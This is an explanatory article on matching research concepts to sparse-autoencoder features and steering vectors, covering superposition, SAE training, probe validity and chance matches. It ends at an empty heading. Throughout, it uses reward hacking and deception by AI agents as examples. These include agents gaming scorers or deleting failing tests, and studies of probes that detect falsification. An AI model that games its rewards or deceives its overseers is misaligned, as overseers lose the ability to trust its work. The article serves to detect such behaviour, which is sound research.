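# Linking Research Concepts to Sparse Autoencoder Features and Steering Vectors in Language Models

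## What is being linked: written concepts, features, directions and subspaces

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers use written concepts to describe what these models do. Examples include reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score in a way its designers did not intend; in-context learning, in which it picks up a task from examples in the prompt; and emotional valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling in a text is. The network itself contains only numbers, so interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, have to find what in the model, if anything, corresponds to a concept defined in words.

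A link is a claim that a written concept corresponds to a particular object inside a model, and it always concerns one layer of one model. For example, in *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the concept of text in Portuguese and asked them to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 candidates at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. A feature is an entry in a dictionary that a second, smaller network has learned from the model's internal activity. Other researchers estimate a direction from texts they have labelled for the concept. If one direction does not capture the concept, they look for a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of several directions.

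### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector at layer $l$ for the token in position $i$ is called an activation, which Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) write as $h_{l,i}$. It has $d$ entries. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, $d$ is 4,096 and there are 36 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,600 activations of 4,096 numbers each.

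Each layer computes an update from the vectors that reach it and adds the update to them, so the activation after any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the description of it as a shared channel goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Layers read from the sum and write to it linearly, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the model's behaviour, as a later review of the framework paper explains. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect any single entry of the vector to mean anything by itself. Searching entry by entry relies on an arbitrary choice of axes, so it makes more sense to look for directions, which keep their role when the whole space is rotated.

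The study *Talking Heads* provides some direct evidence that layers communicate through small subspaces of the residual stream. It traced a mechanism in which earlier layers write into these subspaces and later layers read from them. In GPT-2, it located one such subspace with three dimensions.

### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Xu and colleagues, who credit it to a 2023 paper by Park and others, describe it as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear structures in their activation space. In the simplest version, each concept has a direction, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. This is still a hypothesis, and some concepts seem to need more than one dimension, but it gives researchers something specific to look for.

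It also raises the question of how a model could represent more things than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model trained on much of the internet presumably represents far more things than that. The standard account of how it could do so is Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). They trained small networks on synthetic data with sparse properties, meaning that most of the properties were absent from any given input. When the properties were sparse enough, the networks represented more of them than they had dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition causes interference, in which a strong signal along one direction leaks into the readings of others, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter the leak out.

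High-dimensional spaces can keep interference between directions small because they contain very large sets of vectors that are almost at right angles. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* bases its explanation on this fact. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64 in size, so each interferes with the other by under two per cent. Directions for related concepts may well lie much closer together.

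Superposition would also explain why single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two by what the superposition hypothesis adds, which is that the represented properties correspond to directions and that these properties outnumber the dimensions. If both claims hold, the directions exist, but inspecting individual neurons will not reveal them.

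### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions without deciding in advance what they stand for. It is a small network that takes an activation $h$, rewrites it as a short list of strengths, and rebuilds the activation from the list. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give, with the letters changed to match the rest:

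$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{f} z_f\, d_f$$

The first equation, the encoder, computes one weighted sum of the activation for each dictionary entry, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these sums to zero. The result is the sparse code $z$. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each entry's decoder direction $d_f$ by its strength $z_f$ and adds the results to a constant vector. A feature is one entry $f$, with a strength $z_f$ on each token and a fixed direction $d_f$.

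Training adjusts all the weights to make two quantities small at once:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use many features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Early SAEs took $S$ to be the sum of the feature strengths (an L1 penalty). This penalty grows with each feature's strength, so it also pushes down the strengths of features that should be active. Two later designs control more directly which features are active. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest entries and zeroes the others. A JumpReLU SAE, the type in Gemma Scope 2, learns a threshold for each feature, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features.

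The dictionaries contain many features, but only a few are active on any token. For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained dictionaries of about 64,000 features, sixteen times the model's 4,096 dimensions, and allowed 50 or 100 to be active per token.

An SAE's training objective doesn't specify any concepts, so people work out what each feature responds to after training. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect the texts that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common. The answer, a few words long, becomes the feature's label. A concept from a paper may not have a feature of its own. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) points out that an ordinary SAE often spreads one concept over several features and lets one feature respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers also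 disagree about whether features are real units of the model.

Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for the property that a network represents, whereas most SAE papers use it for the dictionary entry. McDougall and colleagues call the entries "latents" to keep the two apart. The distinction matters whichever term is used, because a link is the claim that an entry and a concept match.

### Reading a direction and writing it

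Once researchers have a direction they can do two things with it. They can read it, by measuring how far an activation extends along it. For a direction $d$ of length 1 that is the projection, the sum of the products of matching entries, written $h \cdot d$. Or they can write it, by adding some multiple of it to the activation while the model is running:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

This is the steering equation, and any vector used this way is a steering vector. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, which is towards the concept when $\alpha$ is positive and away from it when $\alpha$ is negative. The model's weights do not change, and the later layers compute from the altered sum. The equation is the same whether $d$ is a feature's decoder direction or a concept direction, such as the difference between the mean activation on texts that show a concept and the mean on texts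 that do not.

Qwen-Scope gives an example of steering with each sign. In one, a model given an English prompt switched to Chinese halfway through its answer. The Qwen Team ranked the features by their strength on the faulty text, found a Chinese-language feature (number 6159) near the top, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. In the other, the team amplified a feature for classical Chinese (number 36398), and a story in modern Chinese continued in a classical style. These two examples, which the team picked, show what steering is for more than how often it works.

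Hussein and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different operation. They change the feature's strength in the code, decode the result, and replace the original activation with the reconstruction. Increasing the strength by $\alpha$ moves the reconstruction by $\alpha d_f$, as in the equation above. However, this replacement discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which plain addition keeps.

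Reading and writing look like mirror images, and with directions at right angles they would be. Superposition spoils the symmetry. Take a space with just two dimensions and two directions of length 1 in it, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose that a model has built an activation from two parts of the first and one part of the second:

$$h = 2d_1 + 1d_2 = (2.6,\ 0.8)$$

The projection on $d_1$ is 2.6, although the model put in only 2. The extra 0.6 has leaked over from $d_2$. Now steer with the second direction alone, at strength 1.5:

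$$h + 1.5\,d_2 = (2.6,\ 0.8) + (0.9,\ 1.2) = (3.5,\ 2.0)$$

The projection on $d_1$ has risen from 2.6 to 3.5, even though the vector we added was not $d_1$. In general, adding $\alpha d$ changes the projection on any other direction $w$ by $\alpha\,(d \cdot w)$, so it affects every direction that is not orthogonal to $d$. If the output text changes, we cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which of these directions was responsible.

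In this small case, $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$ is a better vector for reading the activation, because its dot product with $d_1$ is 1 and with $d_2$ is 0. It gives exactly 2 both before and after steering. So the best vector for detecting a concept can differ from the vector that the model adds when the concept is present. SAEs allow for this by learning the encoder's weights separately from the decoder's. McDougall and colleagues initialize the two as copies of each other and then let them diverge during training.

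This method fails when there are more directions than dimensions. If we add a third direction, $d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, no nonzero vector in the plane is at right angles to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, so $d_1$ no longer has a perfect reader. When $d_3$ alone is active, with strength 1, $w_1$ gives −1.2. An encoder that sets negative values to zero then outputs zero, correctly indicating that $d_1$ is absent. This is the nonlinear filtering in the superposition account. But when $d_1$ and $d_3$ are both active with strength 1, $w_1$ gives −0.2, and the encoder outputs zero even though $d_1$ is present. Both the model and the SAE therefore depend on sparsity, which makes such coincidences rare.

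### Where the methods came from, and the dictionaries now in use

Researchers first matched named concepts to network internals in image classifiers. In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, which compared the parts of an image where a single unit was active with the parts that people had labeled as a concept, such as a lamp or grass. A year later, Kim and colleagues used directions instead of single units. They derived each direction, called a concept activation vector, from a linear classifier that separated the activations for examples of a concept from those for other images. Both methods started with a concept and searched for the unit or direction that corresponded to it.

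SAEs reverse the order, since the dictionary comes first and someone then has to search it. The LessWrong forum's topic page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists a December 2022 interim report on the method and Anthropic's October 2023 paper on decomposing language models, "Towards Monosemanticity". In 2024 Anthropic reported millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models.

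Training a full set of SAEs is expensive, so most researchers work with dictionaries that others have published. Tan and colleagues searched Gemma Scope, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 256,000 features at every layer, and of up to a million at four layers of each model, with separate versions for the chat models. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. All but one of the seven are base models, which have not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and this matters for research on how assistants behave. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* adds two of Meta's models.

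Newer releases tend to be smaller and come from individuals. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, May 2026) announced that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, had added middle-layer SAEs for several Qwen models and for Olmo 3 32B. Neuronpedia also lists David Chanin's June 2026 set for Gemma 4, which includes a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the 31-billion-parameter model. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a more recent Qwen model, but its maker trained it only on programming text, so it is a poor place to look for emotional valence. The DeepMind team, the largest supplier of SAEs, wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs, even as it released the most comprehensive set so far.

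### Three claims that a link can make

Someone who reports finding the Portuguese feature in a model may be making any of three claims. The first is that the concept is readable, meaning that the feature's strength distinguishes Portuguese texts from others, including English texts about Portuguese. The second is that changing the feature is effective, so that adding its direction makes the model write Portuguese, or removing it makes the model stop. The third is that the model uses the feature, meaning that without any intervention, later layers compute the next Portuguese word from this component of the activation. These claims are easy to confuse. Yang and colleagues, whose method reserves one slot in the SAE for each concept, write that one can check whether the model is using a relation, such as a person's city of birth, by observing whether its slot is active. That observation alone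 supports only the claim that the relation is readable, though they also intervene on the slots. A direction can be readable even if no later layer uses it. Successful steering doesn't show that the model uses the direction either, because steering can change the output through a neighbouring direction, as adding $d_2$ raised the reading on $d_1$, or by pushing the activation to a value it would never reach without intervention.

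## Turning a concept from a paper into a test

All three claims depend on being able to tell examples of the concept from everything else. This is easy for text in Portuguese but much harder for reward hacking or in-context learning, because researchers coined these terms for patterns in model behavior, and a description of behavior does not yet identify anything inside the model. To test a link, researchers first have to replace the term with a set of texts or model runs sorted into examples and non-examples. What a positive result can mean depends largely on how they sort them.

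### What the name of a technique can refer to

The name of a technique can refer to at least four things. "In-context learning", for example, may refer to text that discusses the technique, such as a survey article. It may also refer to text or computation that carries it out, such as a prompt with three English words and their French translations followed by a fourth English word, together with whatever the layers do with that prompt. It may refer to the behaviour of giving better answers as the prompt gains examples. Or it may refer to a category that researchers use to group such cases, which may have no counterpart in the model. A model could handle translation and arithmetic examples by unrelated mechanisms, and the term would still be useful to researchers.

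Finding a feature for the topic of in-context learning requires different data from finding one for the mechanism. A feature that is active on survey articles about in-context learning is a topic feature, and it may well be inactive while the model is learning a task from examples. Someone who searched only with articles would find the topic feature and might report it as the mechanism.

Reward hacking poses a further difficulty because its definition depends on what the designers intended. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test. This is a hack if the designers wanted working code, but good work if the test was obsolete and they had asked for a clean-up. The agent's output could be the same in both cases, and its activations need not differ unless the prompt lets the model infer the intention. So even a model that hacks constantly may have no single feature or direction that corresponds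 to "reward hacking".

### A definition and its opposite

Turning a concept into a test starts with a definition that a stranger could apply. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, studies language models as text annotators and explains that an annotator given only a concept's name relies on whatever it already associates with that name, which nobody can check. Pita instead splits the concept into components. The moral concept of care, for instance, requires that a text presents a being as suffering, that the author treats the suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance on it, and that the case is distinct from fairness, loyalty or authority. Some components detect the concept, and others distinguish it from similar concepts. For reward hacking, the detecting components might be that the agent got credit and that the intended goal was not met. A distinguishing component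 would be that the agent exploited the scoring, which separates a hack from an honest mistake that the scorer missed.

The next step is to choose the concept's opposite. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write contrasting stories for 1,036 pairs of concepts. They argue that a concept's label does not specify a direction until someone says what the concept is contrasted with. For example, their guidance contrasts reward hacking with genuine goal pursuit. One agent works in earnest at the task, while the other games the scoring to get credit for a goal it has not met. They describe the difference as "whether one actually solves the problem or just appears to".

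A small example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a model stores three properties of a story along three perpendicular directions: whether the agent solved the problem, whether it got credit, and whether it broke a rule.

| Story | Solved | Credited | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hack | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Genuine success | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With genuine success as the opposite, the concept direction (the difference of the two means) is

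$$d_{\text{success}} = (0,1,1) - (1,1,0) = (-1,\ 0,\ 1)$$

and with honest failure,

$$d_{\text{failure}} = (0,1,1) - (0,0,0) = (0,\ 1,\ 1)$$

The cosine between $d_{\text{success}}$ and $d_{\text{failure}}$ is 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart even though both were built from the same hacking stories. On $d_{\text{success}}$, hacks score 1, genuine successes score −1, and honest failures fall midway, at 0. On $d_{\text{failure}}$, hacks score 2, honest failures score 0, and genuine successes fall midway, at 1. Each direction perfectly separates the two kinds of text used to build it but doesn't clearly classify the kind that was left out.

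A third possible opposite is rule-following, which leaves open whether the agent succeeds. If half the rule-following stories end in credited success and half in failure, their mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the direction becomes (−0.5, 0.5, 1). A story about an agent that breaks a rule and gets no credit then scores 1, twice as much as a hack that breaks no stated rule. If the story writer happened to write more successes than failures, the direction would unintentionally move towards $d_{\text{success}}$.

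Researchers have used quite different contrasts. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) looked for SAE features in a reward model, the network that scores another model's output, by comparing reward-hacking steps with normal reasoning steps. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of a model, one trained to hack and one control. *IR³* (2026) flags a feature if its contribution to the reward on hacked examples is unusually high relative to the feature's average over the SAE's training data, rather than over a set of opposite examples.

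Scherbakov and colleagues argue that subtracting a named opposite works better than subtracting an average of other concepts. Their example is calm. Subtracting the mean of many other emotions, most of them negative, gives a direction that mostly follows the general axis from unpleasant to pleasant and shifts whenever the list of emotions changes. Subtracting anxious stories keeps the direction tied to one contrast. But the direction then represents calm relative to anxiety, and a bored or sleepy character may land anywhere on it.

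### Collecting the texts and fixing the criterion

After defining the concept and its opposite, the researcher collects positive and negative examples. The most informative negatives are hard negatives, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but aren't. For reward hacking, these include an essay that explains reward hacking, a story of honest failure, and a run in which the agent earned full marks with a strange but legitimate solution. The researcher also needs neutral texts, such as recipes, because a measured difference between hacks and their opposite could come entirely from the opposite.

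The essay is especially important because a feature for the phrase "reward hacking" would pass any test whose positives contain the phrase. Scherbakov and colleagues counted how often their stories name the concept they illustrate, and for the median pair no story does. The stories therefore depict the concept rather than discuss it. But a model that reads about a cheating agent is not itself cheating, so testing whether the same direction is active when the model games its own tests requires the model's own runs. Fine-tuned models provide such runs, but with a confound. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking*, the label records which version of the model was running, so a classifier can succeed by detecting anything the fine-tuning changed, including style.

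Everything else should be the same on both sides. Scherbakov and colleagues had the generator write a shared setup first and then both stories from it, so that the characters and the situation match. Length, topic and style need the same care, and so does the answer format. If every positive ends with the model about to write "Yes", a direction for "Yes" will look like a direction for the concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, recommends breaking the connection between the output symbol and the meaning of the answer, and reporting a check that it is broken. (A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations.)

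The last step is to fix the success criterion before looking at the results. Otherwise, a researcher could choose a criterion afterwards that makes the same probe look near-perfect or nearly useless. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on recorded runs of AI agents under pressure. Its AUROC, the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, was 0.979. At a threshold that raised a false alarm on two per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the positive runs. When the threshold was set for a one per cent false alarm rate, it caught 18.9 per cent.

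Large dictionaries make this worse. If a feature's strengths on five positives and five negatives were random, it would rank all the positives on top with a probability of 1 in 252. About 520 of the 131,072 features in the dictionary used in the Portuguese task would therefore pass by luck. Testing on texts held out from the search removes most of these, but a small held-out set leaves a feature's accuracy uncertain. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) built directions for three concepts related to reward hacking from 60 pairs each and tested each direction on another 20 pairs. Every direction ordered all 20 correctly, but one that orders only 86 per cent of such pairs correctly would still get 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. The held-out pairs were also built the same way as the others, so they contained no new kinds of hard negatives.

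### Construct validity

Psychologists cannot measure intelligence or anxiety directly, so they accumulate evidence that a test score reflects the intended concept. They call this construct validity. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies the idea to language models and distinguishes it from reliability, the stability of the score. It cites a case in which GPT-4 solved 97.5 per cent of a set of false-belief problems, but none when the object was on a box instead of in it. The first score therefore probably didn't measure an understanding of beliefs.

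High agreement between annotators also shows that labels are reliable, but they can still be wrong. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read speed-dating transcripts and judged how attracted people were to each other. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had mistaken negative words for signs of rejection. This matters for linking concepts to features because language models now write and label many of the texts that define a concept, and a second model that approves the labels may share the first model's mistakes.

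A test has content validity if its examples cover the whole concept. *AgentDecept* divides deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation, but falsification dominates its positive examples, so its combined detector's AUROC of 0.943 mostly reflects performance on falsification. Such gaps can weaken detection, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* for probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. A single universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper bound because they chose the probes after seeing the results. Similarly, a feature labelled "the deception feature" may represent only one kind of deception that was common in the test set.

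Convergent validity requires that different ways of measuring the concept agree. *Don't Ask* (2026) checked its probes for internal states by steering along them. A judge compared two replies to the same message, steered in opposite directions, and picked the one closer to the named state. The judge's accuracy rose with steering strength in 30 of 32 model-concept pairs. This is useful evidence, but probing and steering along the same direction are not fully independent checks, and a direction that mixes the state with a similar one could pass both. Agreement across different kinds of material addresses this problem better. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), vectors extracted from coding environments also reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks, so they cannot encode only information about code.

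Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that the measure should not respond to neighbouring concepts. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, including those of Natarajan and colleagues, learn the label "the instruction was deceptive". *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that this is a different label from "the model lied", and gives the rate at which the two agree when both instructions are equally common:

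$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 10 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 60 per cent when told to deceive, the instruction and behaviour labels agree on 75 per cent of trials. If it always obeys, they agree on every trial, and such data cannot show whether the probe has learned to detect the instruction or the lying. The study scored such probes on the model's actual answers in a game, and they did not rank lying consistently.

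A direction can have discriminant validity even if its concept is related to neighbouring ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates reward-seeking, a broad tendency to do what one believes will be rewarded, from reward hacking, a specific strategy for raising the reward. In two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack, the training made behaviour more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. The two concepts are therefore related to some degree, so we should expect a direction for reward hacking to respond somewhat to reward-seeking, and it fails the test only if its responses don't distinguish the two.

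Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two measures concern the same thing because they have the same name. The mistake would be easy to make with the reward-hacking features in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, *IR³* and *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking*. These features come from different contrasts, and the first set belongs to a reward model while the last belongs to fine-tuned text generators. Until someone scores them on the same texts, there is little reason to assume that they all represent the same thing. Shared names can also mislead across disciplines, and an appendix to *Represented but misread* (2026) lists "false friends", words that have one meaning in psychology and another in machine learning.

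The amount of validity evidence a link needs depends on the claim. Lin requires little evidence for using a model as a text classifier, but much more, including interventions on the network, for claiming that the model implements a psychological process. This distinction is similar to the one between a concept that can be read from a model and one that the model uses.

### A psychological construct split into components

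Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, carried out most of these steps for social-comparison jealousy, the feeling of being diminished by someone else's success. Psychological theory gives it several antecedents, and they took the two they considered central: superiority (the other person does better) and relevance (the domain matters to one's sense of self). Human ratings that they cite suggest how the two combine. Envy rose from 1.0 to 2.1 when the other person was superior in an irrelevant domain, and to 4.0 when the domain was relevant.

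For jealousy and for each component, Gemini-3-Pro wrote 200 pairs of short scenes that differ only in the target factor. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next singer either sounds professional or forgets the words. Shou and Guan added the day of the week as a placebo because it should have nothing to do with jealousy. They ran the scenes through eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between the two versions of the scenes. In the middle and late layers, these directions ordered held-out pairs correctly nearly 100 per cent of the time.

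They then removed from each factor's direction whatever it shared with the other factors, and turned to a second set of scenes that combine the factors. For each layer they fitted

$$\tilde{s}_{\text{jealousy}} \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i\, \tilde{s}_i$$

where each $\tilde{s}$ is the standardised projection of the activation on one direction. Superiority and relevance got clearly positive weights and the weekday a weight near zero. From the middle layers on, relevance gained on superiority and roughly matched or overtook it by the end. Steering gave the same picture. Adding either factor's direction raised the model's jealousy rating on a five-point scale, subtracting it lowered the rating, and the weekday direction did little.

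The placebo is the best part of the design because it shows that an arbitrary direction of the same size doesn't change the ratings. But the weekday has very little to do with jealousy, so sadness or general unpleasantness would have been a harder test of whether the directions are specific to jealousy.

Shou and Guan conclude from their regression that superiority works as a trigger and relevance as a multiplier, but their equation only adds the factors. It has no term for the product of the two, so it cannot detect multiplication. An additive equation can fit well even when the factors interact. For example, their rule for scoring the scenes assigns 5 when both factors are present, 2 for superiority alone and 1 otherwise, so relevance matters only if the other person is superior. If all four combinations were equally common, a purely additive formula would still account for 79 per cent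 of the variance in these scores. Because all the terms are projections of the same activation, a good fit shows that the directions vary together, but not that the model computes jealousy from the factors.

Shou and Guan also kept only the pairs on which the model's own answer agreed with the label, which inflates the accuracy. The scores for the combined scenes come from the rule rather than from human ratings. The superiority direction comes from the last token of a prompt that asks whether the other person's advantage is "High" or "Low", so it may partly encode the word "High". Adding that could raise a rating on any scale. The weekday placebo rules this out only if its direction came from the same kind of question. Steering with the superiority direction while the model rates something unrelated, such as how formal the scene is, would test for this. The study gives fairly good evidence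 that both factors are readable and that their directions affect the ratings, but weak evidence for the theory of how they combine.

### Whether human words fit

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that it is a mistake to start from a human word, as this procedure does. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so that each has some concepts the other lacks, and even concepts that seem to match differ on inspection. Their example of an apparent match is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single unit that tracked the sentiment of texts reasonably well. Calling it by the human word encourages researchers to stop looking for where it departs from sentiment. As an example of machine concepts that people lack, they cite those of the chess program AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues extracted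 new concepts from it and taught them to four top grandmasters.

Alternatively, they add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, while the rest of the model stays fixed. In one trial, the new word stood for answers that Gemma itself rates as good. When they asked for extremely good answers in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The difference is small, but Gemma gives nearly everything a 4.

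The objection is partly a warning about confirmation bias, which hard negatives and a criterion fixed in advance address reasonably well. Linking a concept to an object in the model means claiming that the object separates examples of the concept from near misses to a stated degree. The model's concept doesn't have to be identical to ours. If the sentiment neuron responds to something else, a good set of near misses should reveal it. The human concept is also often the one that matters. People who want to know whether a coding agent cheats are asking about cheating as they define it, and if nothing in the model corresponds to that, they need the test to show that.

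This reply doesn't help with concepts that nobody thought to test. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept that SAEs have tended to lose to simpler methods when the concept is an input, as in detecting or steering towards something named in advance. They argue that SAEs are useful when the concept is an output, because they enumerate candidates that no one had to name. In one study they cite, a model had written the first line of a couplet, ending in "it", and a feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model wrote the second line, which ended with that word. Once a researcher has put such a candidate into words, annotators can check it against new texts without using the activations, so it can go through the same tests as a concept from a paper.

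Peng and colleagues, however, call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if they know the concept well. For example, surprise turned out to predict clicks on headlines. This method still cannot find concepts that have no human description. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description might be possible for any concept, and object mainly that it would be cumbersome. Length is a serious problem in conversation but a smaller one in a test, where the definition can run to a paragraph, as Pita's definition of care nearly does.

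## Finding the sparse autoencoder features that match a concept

Once researchers have a definition of the concept, an opposite and two sets of texts, the next step is to search a dictionary of features. They can search the feature labels, rank the features by how differently they respond to the two sets of texts, correlate the features with human ratings, or have an AI agent run the search. They can also avoid the search by training an SAE with features reserved for the concepts.

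### Searching the labels

The method that needs the least compute is to search for features whose labels are similar in meaning to a phrase, such as "text in Portuguese". An embedding model converts every label into a vector in advance, placing texts with similar meanings close together. It then converts the phrase, and the search returns the labels whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the phrase's vector. Neuronpedia offers this kind of search, which takes seconds because the language model does not have to run.

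This method searches descriptions of features, and a description of a few words can be wrong or too vague. Researchers can score a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity, but the search still returns badly scored labels. Labels also tend to blur the difference between an example of something and a discussion of it. Tan and colleagues use feature 41424 as the expert reference for text in Portuguese. In one test it had a strength of 20.96 on a Portuguese passage and 33.67 on an English description of the language. "Portuguese language" would be a fair label for the feature, but a searcher could not tell from it which of the two texts to expect. Label search is good for collecting candidates, which then need testing on texts.

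### Ranking features by contrast

A researcher who already has positive and contrast texts can skip the labels. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features that correspond to the Big Five personality traits. They had a language model write pairs of texts with the same situation and sentence structure, in which a person behaves, say, like an extravert in one and like an introvert in the other. They ran the texts through the model, converted the activations into feature strengths, and kept each feature's highest strength in each text. For every feature they then computed the difference in how often it was active:

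$$\Delta f = \left|\,P(\text{active on positives}) - P(\text{active on negatives})\,\right|$$

A feature stayed on the list if the absolute value of this difference exceeded a threshold and the feature was active on a large enough share of the texts on at least one side. Using the absolute value kept features for introversion on the list too. Finally, they steered with each candidate, because features that track a trait in the input do not always have much effect on the output.

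How often a feature is active is only one possible score, and the choice matters. Tan and colleagues published the strengths of several features on eight Portuguese sentences and twelve controls, such as English sentences about Portuguese. From these figures one can work out how four of the features fare under different scores:

| Feature | Difference in frequency | Difference in mean strength | AUROC |
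|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 | 0.42 | 15.7 | 1.000 |
| 27283 | 0.42 | 8.0 | 0.958 |
| 49607 | 0.92 | 5.1 | 1.000 |
| 114418 | −0.08 | 4.4 | 0.708 |

Ranking by frequency puts feature 49607 far ahead, ranking by mean strength puts feature 41424 first, and AUROC does not distinguish between them. Feature 41424, the expert reference, is weakly active on seven of the twelve controls, so a frequency threshold of 0.5 would have excluded it. Mean strength has the opposite bias because it favours features with large values in general.

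The method for combining a text's token strengths into one number also matters. Taking the maximum, as Zhang and colleagues do, lets a single word determine the score. Feature 49607 reached 5.56 on a Portuguese loanword in an English sentence, but no more than 2.96 on any token in one of the real Portuguese sentences. When Tan and colleagues averaged the three highest token strengths instead, the feature's AUROC rose from 0.969 to 1.000.

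### Matches by chance

With five texts on each side, about 520 features in a dictionary of 131,072 would pass by luck, as calculated earlier. Larger sets cut this number quickly. If a feature's score varies continuously from text to text but has nothing to do with the concept, it ranks 8 positives above 8 negatives with probability

$$\frac{1}{\binom{16}{8}} = \frac{1}{12{,}870}$$

Among 131,072 features of this kind, about 10 would separate the two sets perfectly. With 10 texts on each side, the probability that a given feature does so falls to 1 in 184,756, and the expected number of such features falls to 0.7. These counts are averages over the whole dictionary, so they hold even if the features are related.

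Real features are sparse, which makes perfect separation by chance much less likely. A feature that is inactive on a positive text ties with every control on which it is also inactive, so it cannot separate the sets perfectly. If each feature were active on a random 1 per cent of texts, the chance that a given feature was active on all 8 positives would be 1 in 10 quadrillion. Only features active on most texts behave like the continuous score above, and an SAE has relatively few of them.

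With sparse features, the bigger danger is that a feature matches something else the texts have in common instead of the concept. If the concept is the Portuguese language and all 8 Portuguese texts describe a morning routine, features for breakfast may be active on all of them. Translating the texts into Spanish and English gives controls that rule out such features.

If a researcher retests 10 accidental matches on 8 held-out texts per side, the expected number that pass is less than 0.001. But the researcher has to choose the features before testing them on the held-out texts. Scoring fifty candidates on those texts and keeping the best would be a second search.

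### Correlating features with human ratings

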